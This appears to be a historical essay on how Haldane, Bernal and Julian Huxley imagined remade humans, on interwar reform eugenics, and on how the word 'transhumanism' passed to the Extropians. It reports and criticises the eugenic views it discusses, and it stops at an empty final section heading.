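# Transhumanism's origins in Huxley, Haldane, Bernal and interwar eugenics, and what historians make of them

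## Interwar eugenics and the futures imagined by Haldane and Bernal

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human species. The biologist Julian Huxley introduced the word into English in its evolutionary sense, but the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal had already described remade human beings in short books of the 1920s. All three wrote when eugenics was respectable science. How much of what they imagined came from eugenics, and does the answer matter to people who hold similar hopes today?

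Eugenics is the programme of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, a Victorian polymath who did early research on heredity, coined the word in 1883. Positive eugenics encourages births among people eugenicists judge superior, for example by cutting taxes for professional couples with children. Negative eugenics prevents births among people they judge inferior, usually by confining them in institutions or sterilising them. Historians use the term "reform eugenics" for an interwar movement, strongest among left-wing biologists, that rejected crude claims about race and class but still aimed to guide human heredity.

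### Support on the left and the right, and what Parliament did

The organised British eugenics movement dates from 1907, when the Eugenics Education Society began work in London as a propaganda body. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, which the Genetics Society invited Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues to write, traces the Eugenics Education Society's dealings with British geneticists. By 1914 it had more than 1,000 members, many of them doctors, lawyers, teachers and clergy. The typical member worried that the lower classes were having more children than the professional classes. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, had given a scientific reason for this worry in 1905, when he wrote that education does for people what manure does for peas, improving the plant but not its offspring. Anyone who accepted this had to conclude that permanent progress could come from breeding but not from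 schools or sanitation.

That argument also appealed to people on the left. McOuat (2013), in *Revisiting Eugenics and the Left*, credits the historian Diane Paul with discrediting the belief that eugenics belonged to the political right. Paul's 1984 article described progressives, socialists and liberals who wanted the state to plan human biology as part of planning society, and Haldane was her leading example. *From eugenics to scientific racism*, published in the Marxist journal International Socialism, lists the economist John Maynard Keynes, the welfare reformer William Beveridge and Leon Trotsky among the supporters of eugenics, and there is no obvious reason for a Marxist publication to exaggerate the left's involvement.

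Socialists could also argue, as conservatives could not, that anyone serious about heredity should equalise conditions before selecting. In a society of rich and poor, nobody can tell whether a child who does badly at school has poor heredity or is simply hungry. This is why, as Aylward and colleagues report from Paul's work, Haldane and others on the left attacked a eugenics that served the existing social order, not eugenics itself.

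Membership lists are a poor guide to how far eugenic beliefs spread. Woodhouse notes in *Eugenics and the Left* that few people joined eugenic societies, and that historians broadly agree that many held eugenic beliefs while refusing the label. That caution applies to both Haldane and Bernal.

Parliament adopted few eugenic measures. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let the authorities confine people they classed as "feeble-minded" indefinitely, but not sterilise them, as some eugenic lobbyists had wished. Parents got income tax rebates, which suited the Society because it regarded the classes who paid income tax as the desirable ones. The Society then campaigned for voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives", citing a 1924 calculation by the statistician R.A. Fisher. Assuming that mental deficiency was a simple recessive trait, Fisher calculated that sterilising everyone who showed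 it would cut its incidence by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by over 40 per cent in three. The Commons rejected the sterilisation bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court had upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, and Germany went much further in the 1930s.

### *Daedalus* and the selection of parents

On 4 February 1923 Haldane, then thirty and Reader in Biochemistry at Cambridge, read a paper on the future of science to a university society called the Heretics. An expanded version became a small book, which went through nine American printings by June 1925. (Some accounts date the book to 1923; the American edition has 1924.) *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) argues that the centre of scientific interest has moved from physics to biology, and that biology will disturb people more. Haldane thought that every new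 biological practice strikes people at first as a perversion and ends up as a ritual. His example was drinking milk, a cow's secretion, which is a disgusting idea until one is used to it and then seems completely natural.

Having prepared his audience, Haldane turned to eugenics and began by mocking it. He complained that the average prophet could imagine nothing better than a eugenic official, a combination of "policeman", "priest" and "procurer", who would take citizens away at intervals to mate with partners chosen by a medical board. He found the idea unoriginal, since Plato had proposed something similar 2,300 years earlier, and thought it showed ignorance of human nature. But he added that the eugenist's aims would probably be achieved "in a very different manner".

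Ectogenesis was Haldane's word for growing a child outside the body. He introduced it in a spoof essay on biology's influence on history, which "a rather stupid undergraduate" will read to his supervisor 150 years in the future. In the student's essay, two scientists named Dupont and Schwarz produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951. They take an ovary from a woman who was in an aeroplane accident, keep it alive in a fluid for five years, and fertilise several of its eggs. The hardest problem is feeding the embryo, which they solve in the fourth year. France is the first country to adopt the method officially, and by 1968 it is producing 60,000 children a year this way. Opposition is stronger elsewhere, and a papal bull and a fatwa from the Caliph, both in 1960, intensify it. By the student's own time ectogenesis is universal, and in Britain women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of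 children.

Haldane's technical figures show why he thought ectogenesis could achieve what eugenists wanted. By the student's day, an ovary can live in fluid for as long as twenty years and release an ovum every month, and 90 per cent of the ova can become children. Over twenty years, one woman's ovary could therefore produce about 240 ova and more than 200 children. Animal breeders could always get many offspring from one good male, but the slow rate at which females bear young limited selection. Ectogenesis removes that limit, so a country can draw its whole next generation from very few parents without officials ordering particular couples to have children together.

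In the future described by Haldane's fictional student, only a "small proportion" of men and women become ancestors, and each generation improves on the last in every respect, from more first-class music to fewer convictions for theft. The student believes that civilisation would have collapsed without ectogenesis because the "less desirable members of the population" were having more children, which was the standard fear of the Eugenics Education Society. The student is condescending about the historical eugenists, saying that they annoyed the classes they "somewhat gratuitously" thought unfit to be parents and provoked a rebellion in Nebraska, but did prepare public opinion. In the student's account, popular resistance to selection was fierce, and Britain adopted its stringent standard a generation after Germany.

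It is hard to tell how much of this Haldane meant, because he left himself several ways to disown it. He made the essayist stupid and had him admit that separating sex from reproduction has had psychological effects "by no means wholly satisfactory". In his own voice, Haldane said that these might be bad dreams and hoped that family life would survive. He also thought that ectogenesis would be "intolerable" under the existing relations between classes and sexes. A reader who takes the book as a warning can cite all of this.

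I do not think it is enough, and the same pages contain plenty of evidence on the other side. Haldane called the student's forecast "neither impossible nor improbable". He suggested, again in his own voice, that selective breeding could one day change a nation's character as fast as its institutions, and he imagined election placards promising more musicians, or a prehensile tail for the voters' great-grandchildren. Even "intolerable" is not a simple condemnation, because Haldane went on to welcome any development that would force society to choose between moral progress and destruction. In 1925 a socialist reviewer reported with approval, in the World Socialist Movement's *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, that he gave the eugenist "short shrift". That is true of the eugenic official, but the book does not reject the eugenist's aim.

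In a 2000 study of Haldane's visionary biology, the historian Mark Adams argued that such speculation was central to Haldane's whole career. Adams focused on *The Last Judgment*, a 1927 sequel in which Haldane followed humanity some 40 million years into the future. He read it as a lifelong credo that connected Haldane's science, politics and popular writing. If Adams is right, *Daedalus* was not just a clever young man's attempt to shock the Heretics.

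### Haldane on actual eugenic policy

Haldane was much more critical of the eugenics of his own day. He had been a founding council member of the Oxford University Eugenics Society in 1914, and Aylward and colleagues think Oxford shaped the kind of eugenics he held. Biologists there taught that every visible character depends on both heredity and environment. A difference between two people may therefore grow, shrink or even reverse when their surroundings change, so nobody can infer a person's heredity from their success.

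In a 1924 essay on eugenics and social reform, Haldane wrote that nobody could settle in advance of evidence how far heredity explained the mental differences between children of different classes. He praised the Eugenics Education Society for persuading some intelligent people to have more children, but attacked its members for opposing measures that helped poor children at the expense of the rich. He did not accept income as a measure of biological worth. In another essay of the period, he wrote that American eugenic practice had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels.

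Events in the early 1930s hardened Haldane's stance. In 1932 he attended the genetics congress at Ithaca, New York, but, according to one biographer, pointedly stayed away from the eugenics congress in New York City. In 1933 he warned London students about the Nazis. He was more timid as president of the Genetical Society. When a member proposed in 1934 that the Society publicly correct Nazi statements about "Jewish blood", Haldane sympathised privately but feared a split. Members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five, which Aylward and colleagues blame on his reluctance to lead.

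Haldane still held, in *The Inequality of Man* (1932), that people differ innately in ability, and he expected advances in biology to make this plain. He saw no conflict between this view and socialism, towards which he was moving, and by the late 1930s he was a Communist. In *Heredity and Politics*, Haldane (1938) denied that the existing knowledge of human heredity justified German compulsory sterilisation or the expulsion of Jews from many walks of life. He expected critics to attribute this to his politics, and replied that opinion on the subject did not follow party lines, since the National Council of Labour Women had just passed a resolution in favour of sterilising "defectives". Because he objected on the grounds of the current state of the science, he left open a different answer when the science improved.

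### Bernal's three enemies

Bernal thought the future Haldane imagined was too modest. McCray (2015) recalls in *Worldly Devils* that he was a Marxist of a very Cambridge and Bloomsbury kind, and that at least three of his protégés won Nobel prizes. Bernal wrote his first book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist", according to Verso's *Red Scientist*.

Bernal (1929) took the title of *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* from the three traditional enemies of the soul, which he turned into three obstacles to human progress. In his scheme, the world is physical nature, the flesh is the body with its diseases and limits, and the devil is our own desires, fears and stupidities. Bernal imagined progress against each obstacle separately, holding the other two fixed, and then combined the results.

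Bernal proposed leaving the planet to overcome the limits of the physical world. People would build hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, from asteroids and similar debris. Each globe would get its energy from sunlight and house perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people, who would fly around the weightless interior on short wings.

Bernal dismissed eugenics in a few lines of his chapter on the flesh. He granted that eugenists and "apostles of healthy life" might in time fill the world with handsome, healthy, long-lived people, but wrote that "they do not touch the alteration of the species". He saw two ways to do this. The first, which he called Haldane's favourite method, was to alter the germ plasm, the hereditary material. He expected it to be slow and ultimately limited by what flesh and blood can do. He chose the second, which was to rebuild the living body directly.

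Bernal takes the eugenist's perfect man, who lives to 120, as only a starting point. A person begins in an ectogenetic factory, an idea Bernal explicitly credited to Haldane, and spends sixty to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Bernal called this the larval stage. Surgeons then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder filled with fluid, where an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplies it with blood. Its nerves are connected to periscopes, microphones, chemical sensors, crustacean-like limbs for handling objects, and distant instruments. Bernal reasoned that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites on the brain because they consume nine-tenths of the energy in his food. He conceded that the new man would look "strange, monstrous and inhuman", but insisted that normal man was "an evolutionary dead end".

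Bernal then imagined joining the brains together. He argued that if a nerve can connect to an electrical device, it can also connect through that device to another person's brain, by wire or by radio. Several minds lastingly connected in this way would come to function as one organism, sharing feelings and memories. A single brain in its cylinder might last three hundred or a thousand years, but the compound mind would be immortal, barring accidents, because members would pass their memories to the group before new ones replaced them. In the most distant future he could foresee, consciousness might give up organised bodies altogether and become light.

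Bernal had the most difficulty with "the devil", his name for the obstacles within the human mind. He thought people might lose the desire for progress, or find that good food, friendship and love-making satisfied them completely. They might also hate what the mechanisers were doing, and Bernal admitted that he felt this distaste himself when he imagined the bodily changes. He suggested that neither side might win the quarrel and that the human race might split into two kinds.

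In the last chapter, Bernal describes how the split might happen. He gave his general scheme "about an even chance" of coming true. The people to change would be scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population. Leaving the rest alone would save the trouble of converting them, and scientific rulers could use psychology and physiology to keep them docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". He expected this to happen most easily under socialism, because a capitalist state would never let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful, whereas in a secure Soviet state the scientific institutions would gradually become the government.

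Bernal described two possible fates for people who remained unchanged. The better-organised beings might have to "reduce the numbers of the others" in self-defence, until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. Or the new beings might move into space and leave the earth as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed.

Bernal raised two objections to his own prediction. Science needed outside helpers and recruited its best minds from ever wider circles, which would keep scientists from becoming a closed caste. Scientists were also conventional people who would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He thought both obstacles were real but expected them to weaken with time. It is hard to say how much he welcomed the outcome, since he was describing what he thought probable and remarked at the end that the prospect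 somehow fails to satisfy. In a 1968 foreword, he still had "a great attachment" to the book, though he thought the concluding chapters needed the most alteration.

Bernal's politics later became more orthodox. In *The Social Function of Science*, published at the end of the 1930s, he argued that science could not fully develop under capitalism and called for conscious control of all social life. He now wanted science to benefit humanity in general, and he left out the brains in cylinders he had imagined earlier.

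### The geneticists' manifesto of 1939

*Social biology and population improvement*, published in *Nature* on 16 September 1939, ten years after Bernal's book, was the clearest statement of where left-wing geneticists stood. The American geneticist Hermann Muller largely drafted it in reply to Science Service, an American news agency that had asked a number of scientists how one could most effectively improve the world's population genetically. It eventually had twenty-three signatories. Bernal was not among them, but Haldane and Huxley were, as was Lancelot Hogben, the severest critic of the eugenics movement among British biologists.

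The manifesto's signatories rejected only the eugenics then in power, though some later summaries describe the manifesto as a rejection of eugenics itself. They held that nobody could compare the intrinsic worth of individuals until society gave everyone roughly equal opportunities, and they condemned the "unscientific doctrine that good or bad genes are the monopoly of particular peoples". They thought that race prejudice would not disappear until war and economic exploitation did, and that ending these required some kind of world federation.

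But the signatories presented all of these as conditions for improving human heredity. They also asked for economic security for parents, so that having another child would not ruin anyone, and for legal and effective birth control, in which they included voluntary sterilisation, abortion and artificial insemination. The public would need to understand that heredity and environment both matter, and to agree on what to select for. The manifesto proposes health, intelligence and a temperament that favours fellow-feeling over personal success. Control over parentage was always to be voluntary. Under these conditions, the signatories believed, a fairly small number of generations could raise the average person nearly to the level of the most gifted individuals then alive. Editors at the time also saw the manifesto as a plan for improving heredity, and Science News (1939) headlined its report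 *Plan for Improving Population Drawn by Famed Geneticists*.

This is a clear example of reform eugenics, and Haldane's signature on it largely settles where he stood. He shared the aims of eugenics from his student days until at least 1939, but he opposed nearly every eugenic policy that any government had adopted because he thought the science too weak and the class bias too strong.

The website History Reclaimed lists Bernal with Haldane and Muller among prominent defenders of eugenics, sometimes of a so-called "Bolshevik" kind, but Bernal's 1929 book gives little support for this. He took the success of eugenists and public health officers for granted and considered it beside the point. He also assumed in passing that authority would one day control the "quantity and quality of population", which is a eugenicist's assumption, but he built nothing on it. He did share the harsher eugenicists'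 readiness to sort humanity into those who count and those who do not, though his two kinds differ by surgery and outlook and hardly by heredity. His human zoo remains troubling even if he is cleared of eugenics.

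## What Huxley meant by transhumanism, and how it relates to his eugenics

Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wanted the whole species to advance together, whereas Bernal expected it to divide into two kinds. Huxley (1887–1975) was a grandson of T.H. Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, and a brother of the novelist Aldous. His *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942) combined natural selection with the new mathematical genetics, and after the Second World War he became the first Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He also argued for eugenics from the 1920s into the 1960s, so readers may reasonably suspect that his transhumanism was eugenics under a more acceptable name.

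### Where the word came from

The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found that Huxley coined the word in a private note on 11 February 1951. Many accounts, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought, wrongly trace it to 1927 and Huxley's book *Religion Without Revelation*. In the note, Huxley asked himself, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He credited T.S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, where he remembered a doctor using the word "trans-human". The word in the play is "Transhumanised", and a woman says it to the doctor to describe what suffering does to a person on the way to illumination.

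He used the word that April in a two-part lecture in Washington, which the journal *Psychiatry* printed the same year. The word reached a wider public in 1957 through Huxley's *New Bottles for New Wine*, a collection that opens with an essay called "Transhumanism". Dunér thinks the 1927 date probably arose because Huxley also published a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* in 1957.

Others had used the word before Huxley. Jean Coutrot, a French engineer, wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937, but he meant an ideology, unrelated to human evolution, that would unite the various humanisms of his day. Coutrot was a friend of Aldous Huxley, who may have passed the word to his brother Julian, though the historians who raised this possibility doubt that anyone will ever know. In 1940 the Canadian writer W.D. Lighthall used "transhumanism" in an article for the Royal Society of Canada. Two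 scholars think it likely that Julian Huxley read the article, but Dunér points out that they offer no precise evidence, and that Huxley and Lighthall never met or corresponded. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whom Huxley befriended in the late 1940s, had been using "trans-humaine" since the late 1930s. Huxley's claim is therefore limited to having made the word the name of a creed about humanity directing its own evolution.

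Huxley held this creed long before he called it transhumanism. From the 1920s he called it "scientific humanism", but many others used that term for other things, and he came to think it sounded too materialistic. After the war he preferred "evolutionary humanism". He taught that evolution had passed through an inorganic and an organic phase and had now entered a human one. He defined progress as greater control over the environment and independence of it. He believed that natural selection had nearly exhausted its power to produce progress, since the only large-scale advance of the past ten million years was the evolution of human beings. Any further advance, he thought, would have to come from deliberate human choice.

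"Evolutionary" still bothered Huxley because it drew attention to the biological past. In the 1951 note he reasoned that "trans-" implied transformation, pointed forward, and conveyed that "the average of humanity is not enough". He kept using both names and cross-referenced them in the index of *New Bottles for New Wine*.

Huxley was serious about the word "religion", though he had no god in mind. He thought every society needed shared beliefs about human destiny, and that Christianity could no longer supply them. In 1942 his brother Aldous had warned him that a religion occupied with a better future could easily become ruthless, because people behave terribly in pursuit of distant goals.

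### The 1957 essay

Huxley began *Transhumanism* by writing that, after a thousand million years of evolution, the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. He said it is as if man had been appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked. Man cannot resign, Huxley argued, because whatever people do now affects the future of life on earth, whether they mean it to or not.

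In the next paragraph Huxley defined the job as "the fullest realization of man's possibilities", by the individual, the community and the species. He wrote that growth from egg cell to birth is automatic, but how a personality develops after that depends on circumstances and effort, and can go badly wrong. Even the most fortunate people, he thought, live far below their capacity. The first task was therefore to explore human nature as thoroughly as earlier generations had explored the globe.

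Huxley attributed much of the world's unrest to poor people learning from science that nobody need go hungry or stay chronically ill. He welcomed the unrest and expected another wave once people learned that nobody need lack "true satisfaction" either. This second wave would start by destroying ideas and institutions that stood in the way. He called human life so far a "wretched makeshift" and thought knowledge could raise people above it.

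Huxley introduced the name only after all this. He argued that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", whereas before only scattered individuals had done so. He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Once enough people believed in it, he thought, humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

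The practical proposals are more modest than that last comparison. Huxley wanted beautiful towns, because he thought ugly ones immoral, and better education and self-education. He wanted techniques of spiritual development to be available to everyone, since people might learn mystical ecstasy as they learn dancing or tennis. He also wanted a concerted policy to check population growth. The essay contains no machines and nothing like Bernal's brains in cylinders.

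The essay does not use the word "eugenics" either, or mention genes, sterilisation or selected parents. Huxley came closest in the passage on population, where he wrote that the aim must be "quality of people, not mere quantity". Eugenicists had used "quality" in their own sense for decades, and a reader in 1957 who knew Huxley's record would have recognised it. But the policy he drew from the phrase concerned population size. Because the essay does not describe a breeding programme, judging what Huxley had in mind requires looking at what he was writing elsewhere.

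### Huxley's eugenics from 1924 to the 1960s

In May 1924 a columnist in the *New Statesman* declared that nutrition, not heredity, was now the master-word. Huxley (1924), in *Eugenics and heredity*, replied in June that there was no master-word, since every visible trait results from both. Some of his argument was ordinary genetics. Mutations keep arising, and most are harmful, because a complex mechanism is easier to damage than to improve. In nature, selection removes the harmful ones, but he argued that medicine, sanitation and "modern pity" let their carriers live and have children. Good food and sunlight help individuals without changing what they pass on.

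He also judged that the poorest people, who were having the largest families, were "on the whole" the least desirable, but he offered no evidence that their heredity was worse. He thought that sterilisation in Switzerland and several American states had mostly worked well and need not be cruel. He supposed that the methods Haldane described in *Daedalus* might one day make existing eugenics look feeble.

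The historian of science Jessica Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, reports an arithmetical example from Huxley's writings that shows how much the social judgement matters. Huxley supposes that three of every 100 labourers are outstanding and seven defective, while seven of every 100 professionals are outstanding and three defective. The professional class stays the same size while the labouring class grows by doubling.

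| Doublings of the labouring class | Labourers | Professionals | Outstanding | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100 | 3.1% | 6.9% |

Riskin describes the labourers as doubling every two generations, and gives the resulting shares as 3.8 and 6.2 per cent after two generations and about 3 and 6.8 per cent after five. Those figures fit a doubling every generation. Doubling every two generations would give 4.3 and 5.7 per cent after two generations, so either the stated rate or the number of generations must be wrong. Huxley added that movement between the classes would make matters worse, presumably because talented labourers who moved up would then have small families too.

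The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each class passes on its proportions unchanged for ever, which is reasonable only if heredity causes the difference. If poverty causes it, better conditions would remove it, and the birth rate has little to do with it. Huxley should not have made this assumption, since he had insisted in a 1924 letter that only proper experiment could show whether a given difference was hereditary. Riskin reports that he was willing to use salaries as a "rough-and-ready" measure of eugenic fitness, which could not replace an experiment. Even on his own assumptions, the outstanding can never fall below the labourers' 3 per cent, and their number rises from ten to 103 after five doublings.

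Huxley acted on his eugenic views as well as writing about them. In the mid-1920s he wanted society or the state to control the individual's right to have children, and he belonged to the British Social Hygiene Council, which was formed in 1925 and shared personnel with the Eugenics Society. In 1929 he and his former student, the psychiatrist C.P. Blacker, planned a sterilisation clinic at University College Hospital in London, but legal difficulties stopped them. By 1930 he was on the Eugenics Society's committee for legalising sterilisation, which the Commons voted against in 1931.

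*The Science of Life*, which Huxley wrote with H.G. Wells and Wells's son, approves of some six thousand sterilisations in California. It cites an official report that the number of "defectives" in Great Britain had doubled between 1906 and 1927, while the population grew by 14 per cent. The three writers acknowledged that the birth rate among "defectives" had apparently not risen, and that better care was keeping more of the children alive. Sterilisation was to be voluntary, but as Dunér notes, they were content for people to be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" into it. In 1934 Huxley told a public health congress that no responsible person would propose compulsion.

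By the mid-1930s Huxley had moved to the reform eugenics of the left. In his 1936 Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society, *Eugenics and Society*, he predicted that eugenics would inevitably become "part of the religion of the future". He thought the existing class system was damaging human heredity. He argued that to reverse this, society had to identify "genetically inferior stocks" with more certainty and get superior ones to reproduce faster, and that it could do neither without changing the social system. He expected many people to defend the recent German measures, even if some were "crude and unscientific", but warned that a nationalism leading to overpopulation and war would damage heredity in the long run.

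Marianne Sommer has argued that in this phase Huxley mostly saw eugenics as a matter for the future. Dunér thinks this plays down Huxley's commitment, because he wanted equal conditions partly to see which differences were hereditary and then act on them. The 1939 manifesto, which Huxley signed with Haldane, supports Dunér's reading because it also puts equal conditions first and acting on hereditary differences second.

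Huxley's views on race changed more. He had published racist remarks after a stay in America, but in 1935 he and the anthropologist A.C. Haddon wrote *We Europeans*, an attack on Nazi racial theory. They argued that "race" had no scientific meaning for human beings, proposed "ethnic group" instead, and held that the historical mixing of peoples had been beneficial. This did not commit him to thinking that all groups had the same abilities, and in the Galton Lecture a year later he assured his listeners that he did not underrate the genetic differences between classes or "so-called races". UNESCO's 1951 statement on race was firmer, finding no scientific evidence that races differed in innate intellectual or emotional capacity. According to Riskin, Huxley wrote its final wording with the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky.

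He never extended this to individuals. In his 1946 pamphlet proposing a philosophy for UNESCO, he called biological inequality the "bedrock fact" on which eugenics rested. He asked the agency to have the eugenic problem examined carefully, so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". The philosopher John Gray (2022) attributes to the same pamphlet Huxley's demand that a new system of ideas "must jettison the democratic myth of equality", a line that Riskin quotes without a date. Huxley saw no conflict between these views and his work against racism. Selection needs individuals to differ, but it does not need them to belong to races. The title of Bunk's *Julian S. Huxley, the Man Who Put Eugenics Into UNESCO* exaggerates what Huxley achieved, since UNESCO declined to adopt the pamphlet as an official document.

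Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. By then his favourite proposal was donor insemination, an idea he took partly from Hermann Muller, who had drafted the 1939 manifesto. Couples would use the contraceptive pill to separate sex from reproduction, then have children with deep-frozen sperm from "outstanding male donors". He also imagined grafting ova from admired women, years before the first IVF birth.

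Other biologists objected. Peter Medawar argued in 1959 that genetics was far more complicated than it had seemed twenty years earlier, and that nobody knew how to steer human evolution towards a chosen goal. Researchers had also found much more genetic variation in natural populations than they expected. If that variation was useful, breeding towards a single ideal might do harm. In 1965 Dobzhansky, Huxley's collaborator on the race statement, said that no serious scientist would advocate such a programme before human genetics was better understood. Huxley replied to his critics but did not give up the idea.

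### Was transhumanism eugenics renamed?

Riskin comes close to saying so when she quotes Huxley's line about the managing director of evolution and comments that another word for becoming that director was "eugenics".

Good evidence supports her conclusion, some of it from Dunér, who does not share it. The 1957 essay alone is not enough to clear Huxley. He had already given humanity the task of managing evolution in his 1936 Galton Lecture, two decades before the essay. In that lecture he also made eugenics part of "the religion of the future", a phrase he used again in 1951 when he thought of the name transhumanism. The most telling evidence comes from the Washington lecture where he first used the word in public. He said there that eugenics might eventually provide "an overriding, long-term human motive".

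But Riskin's account of the job leaves out Huxley's own description of it, which comes in the next paragraph of the essay and covers education, personality and spiritual life. Her broader portrait of him is also too simple. She presents him as seeing organisms as passive machines built by their heredity. Bernhardt-Radu (2025), in *Helping to Bridge the Gap Between Genetics and Development*, describes him as holding that characters arise anew from the interaction of heredity and development, and traces this view to his Oxford training. The dog's leg and the tobacco plant in the 1924 letter, which grow differently in different conditions, are examples of this interaction. Riskin also writes that the leading evolutionary biologists saw eugenics, genetics and evolution as essentially one science, but Aylward and colleagues found that early geneticists were far from unanimous and that some openly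 opposed eugenics.

The idea that "transhumanism" was a new name for eugenics also fits badly with what Huxley did next. People who rename a discredited cause usually stop using the old name, but Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society two years after publishing the essay, and in 1962 he gave another Galton Lecture, titled "Eugenics in Evolutionary Perspective". The simpler explanation, from the 1951 note, is that he wanted a livelier name than "evolutionary humanism" for a religion.

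Eugenics was part of that religion, but it is harder to say whether the rest depended on it. In a postscript to his 1924 letter, Huxley said he firmly believed that most people were "appallingly far from realising the potentialities of their inheritance", and he supported better houses, food and schools for that reason. But he added that "baboons or savages" could have every such advantage and still not pass the limits set by their heredity. His 1957 essay is largely about the first belief, though he still held the second. In 1962 he complained of a "shortage of brains" able to cope with the modern world, and he thought the human mind had barely changed since the cave-dwellers. On that view, schools and beautiful towns could help people reach their hereditary limits, but only selection could change those limits.

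Dunér argues that Huxley used "transcendence" to mean a change in the body as well as in outlook. A reader today can consistently accept the essay's programme of education and self-development while rejecting the eugenics, but Huxley's long-term vision depended on eugenics.

The historian Paul Weindling made a different charge in 2012, which does not depend on any renaming. He argued that Huxley kept alive an image of eugenics as humane by linking it to the post-war concern for human rights, and so helped to loosen moral restraints on reproduction in the 1960s. Dunér finds the accusation moralistic and does not fully endorse it, but her evidence supports much of it. Huxley's proposals shifted from collective solutions towards individual ones, and by the late 1960s writers on genetic engineering were discussing his donor scheme as a precedent. It is less certain that he changed anyone's mind.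 Dunér thinks the wider cultural and technological trends would probably have been the same if he had never coined the word.

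## Whether modern transhumanism and AI futurism descend from these writers

Huxley died in February 1975, just as others were forming the movement that now uses his word "transhumanism". Most of its members say little about him. Scholars disagree about whether the movement descends from him, partly because "descent" can mean a shared word, a traceable influence or similar ideas.

Dated texts can show who used a word and when, but a shared word proves little about shared ideas. Coutrot's *transhumanisme* of 1937, for example, had nothing to do with human evolution. To show influence, a historian needs evidence that a later writer knew an earlier one's work and took something from it, such as a citation, a letter or a reading list. Similarity between texts is weak evidence of descent, because two writers may reach an idea separately or get it from a common source, and nearly everyone in this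 story knew Darwin's theory and read science fiction.

### Who used the word

In 1988 Tom Bell and Max More, a British philosopher then called Max O'Connor, started the magazine *Extropy* in California. Its readers, the Extropians, were mostly libertarians who hoped that technology would defeat ageing and make governments unnecessary. In 1990 *Extropy* published More's essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy", which many people treat as the founding text of the modern movement.

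Dunér searched the early issues for Huxley's name. In 1991 More printed a glossary of futuristic words that credited "transhuman" to Julian Huxley, without a date, and "transhumanism" to More himself. Both credits were wrong, since Huxley had named his creed "transhumanism" forty years earlier and had borrowed "transhuman" from a play. The glossary also included "ectogenesis" without mentioning Haldane.

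A second glossary, in 1993, no longer mentioned Huxley and redefined a transhuman as someone on the way to becoming "biologically, neurologically, and genetically posthuman". Dunér suggests that Huxley's name beside the new definition might have been an uncomfortable reminder of eugenics, or that the Extropians did not realise he had discussed biological change at all. The glossary alone is not enough to establish the reason, and More may simply have dropped the credit when he rewrote the entry.

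More wrote in 2013 that Huxley's use of "transhumanism" came to light "years after the term was independently coined" by the movement. The 1991 glossary credits Huxley only with "transhuman", so it doesn't refute More, but it shows that he connected Huxley with that word within about a year of publishing his own essay. He may have got the connection from Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, a 1985 book about extending life that he put on a list of recommended books in 1990. It describes a future inhabited by "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". More could easily have added "-ism" himself, but he got "transhuman" from other people, some of whom had read Huxley.

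### Who had read Huxley

In *Cyborg*, a popular American book of 1965, D.S. Halacy recommended Huxley's "transhuman" as a name for a superior being that understands its own potential and can work towards it. In 1967 the psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote to his colleague Anthony Sutich that Huxley had already suggested the word Sutich was looking for, "trans-humanistic". The *Journal of Humanistic Psychology*, which the two men had founded, reprinted Huxley's 1957 essay in 1968. That year Maslow also called for a "transhuman" psychology in the preface to *Toward a Psychology of Being*.

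Halacy's and Maslow's books appear in the teaching papers of Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught courses on the future in New York and later renamed himself FM-2030. Two other books that cite Huxley, Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and Gerald Feinberg's *The Prometheus Project*, also appear there. Esfandiary began using "transhuman" in the late 1960s, and said he must have hit on it while teaching. In 1989, More favourably reviewed Esfandiary's book *Are You a Transhuman?* in *Extropy*.

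The word can therefore be traced from Huxley to More through Halacy, Maslow and Esfandiary, except that no document shows Esfandiary took it from the books he taught. The source is less clear for Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead for later revival and wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972. He later said he could not remember where he first came across the word.

Huxley's ideas also spread without the word "transhumanism". In *Future Shock*, which sold millions of copies, Toffler used Huxley's theory that human evolution was speeding up and referred to four of Huxley's books. The first issues of *Extropy* carried the subtitle "Vaccine for Future Shock". The historian Betty Smocovitis has shown that the astronomer Carl Sagan drew on evolutionary humanism for his television series *Cosmos*. This counts as influence, but by the time such ideas reached the Extropians, few people would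 have known they came from Huxley.

The historian R.S. Deese had already made Dunér's point that the wider trends would probably have been the same without Huxley's word. This is plausible, because futurists of the 1960s and 1970s had DNA, the moon landing and the computer to excite them. It is also compatible with the reading lists, since a writer can influence a movement that would have existed anyway.

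### How far the ideas match

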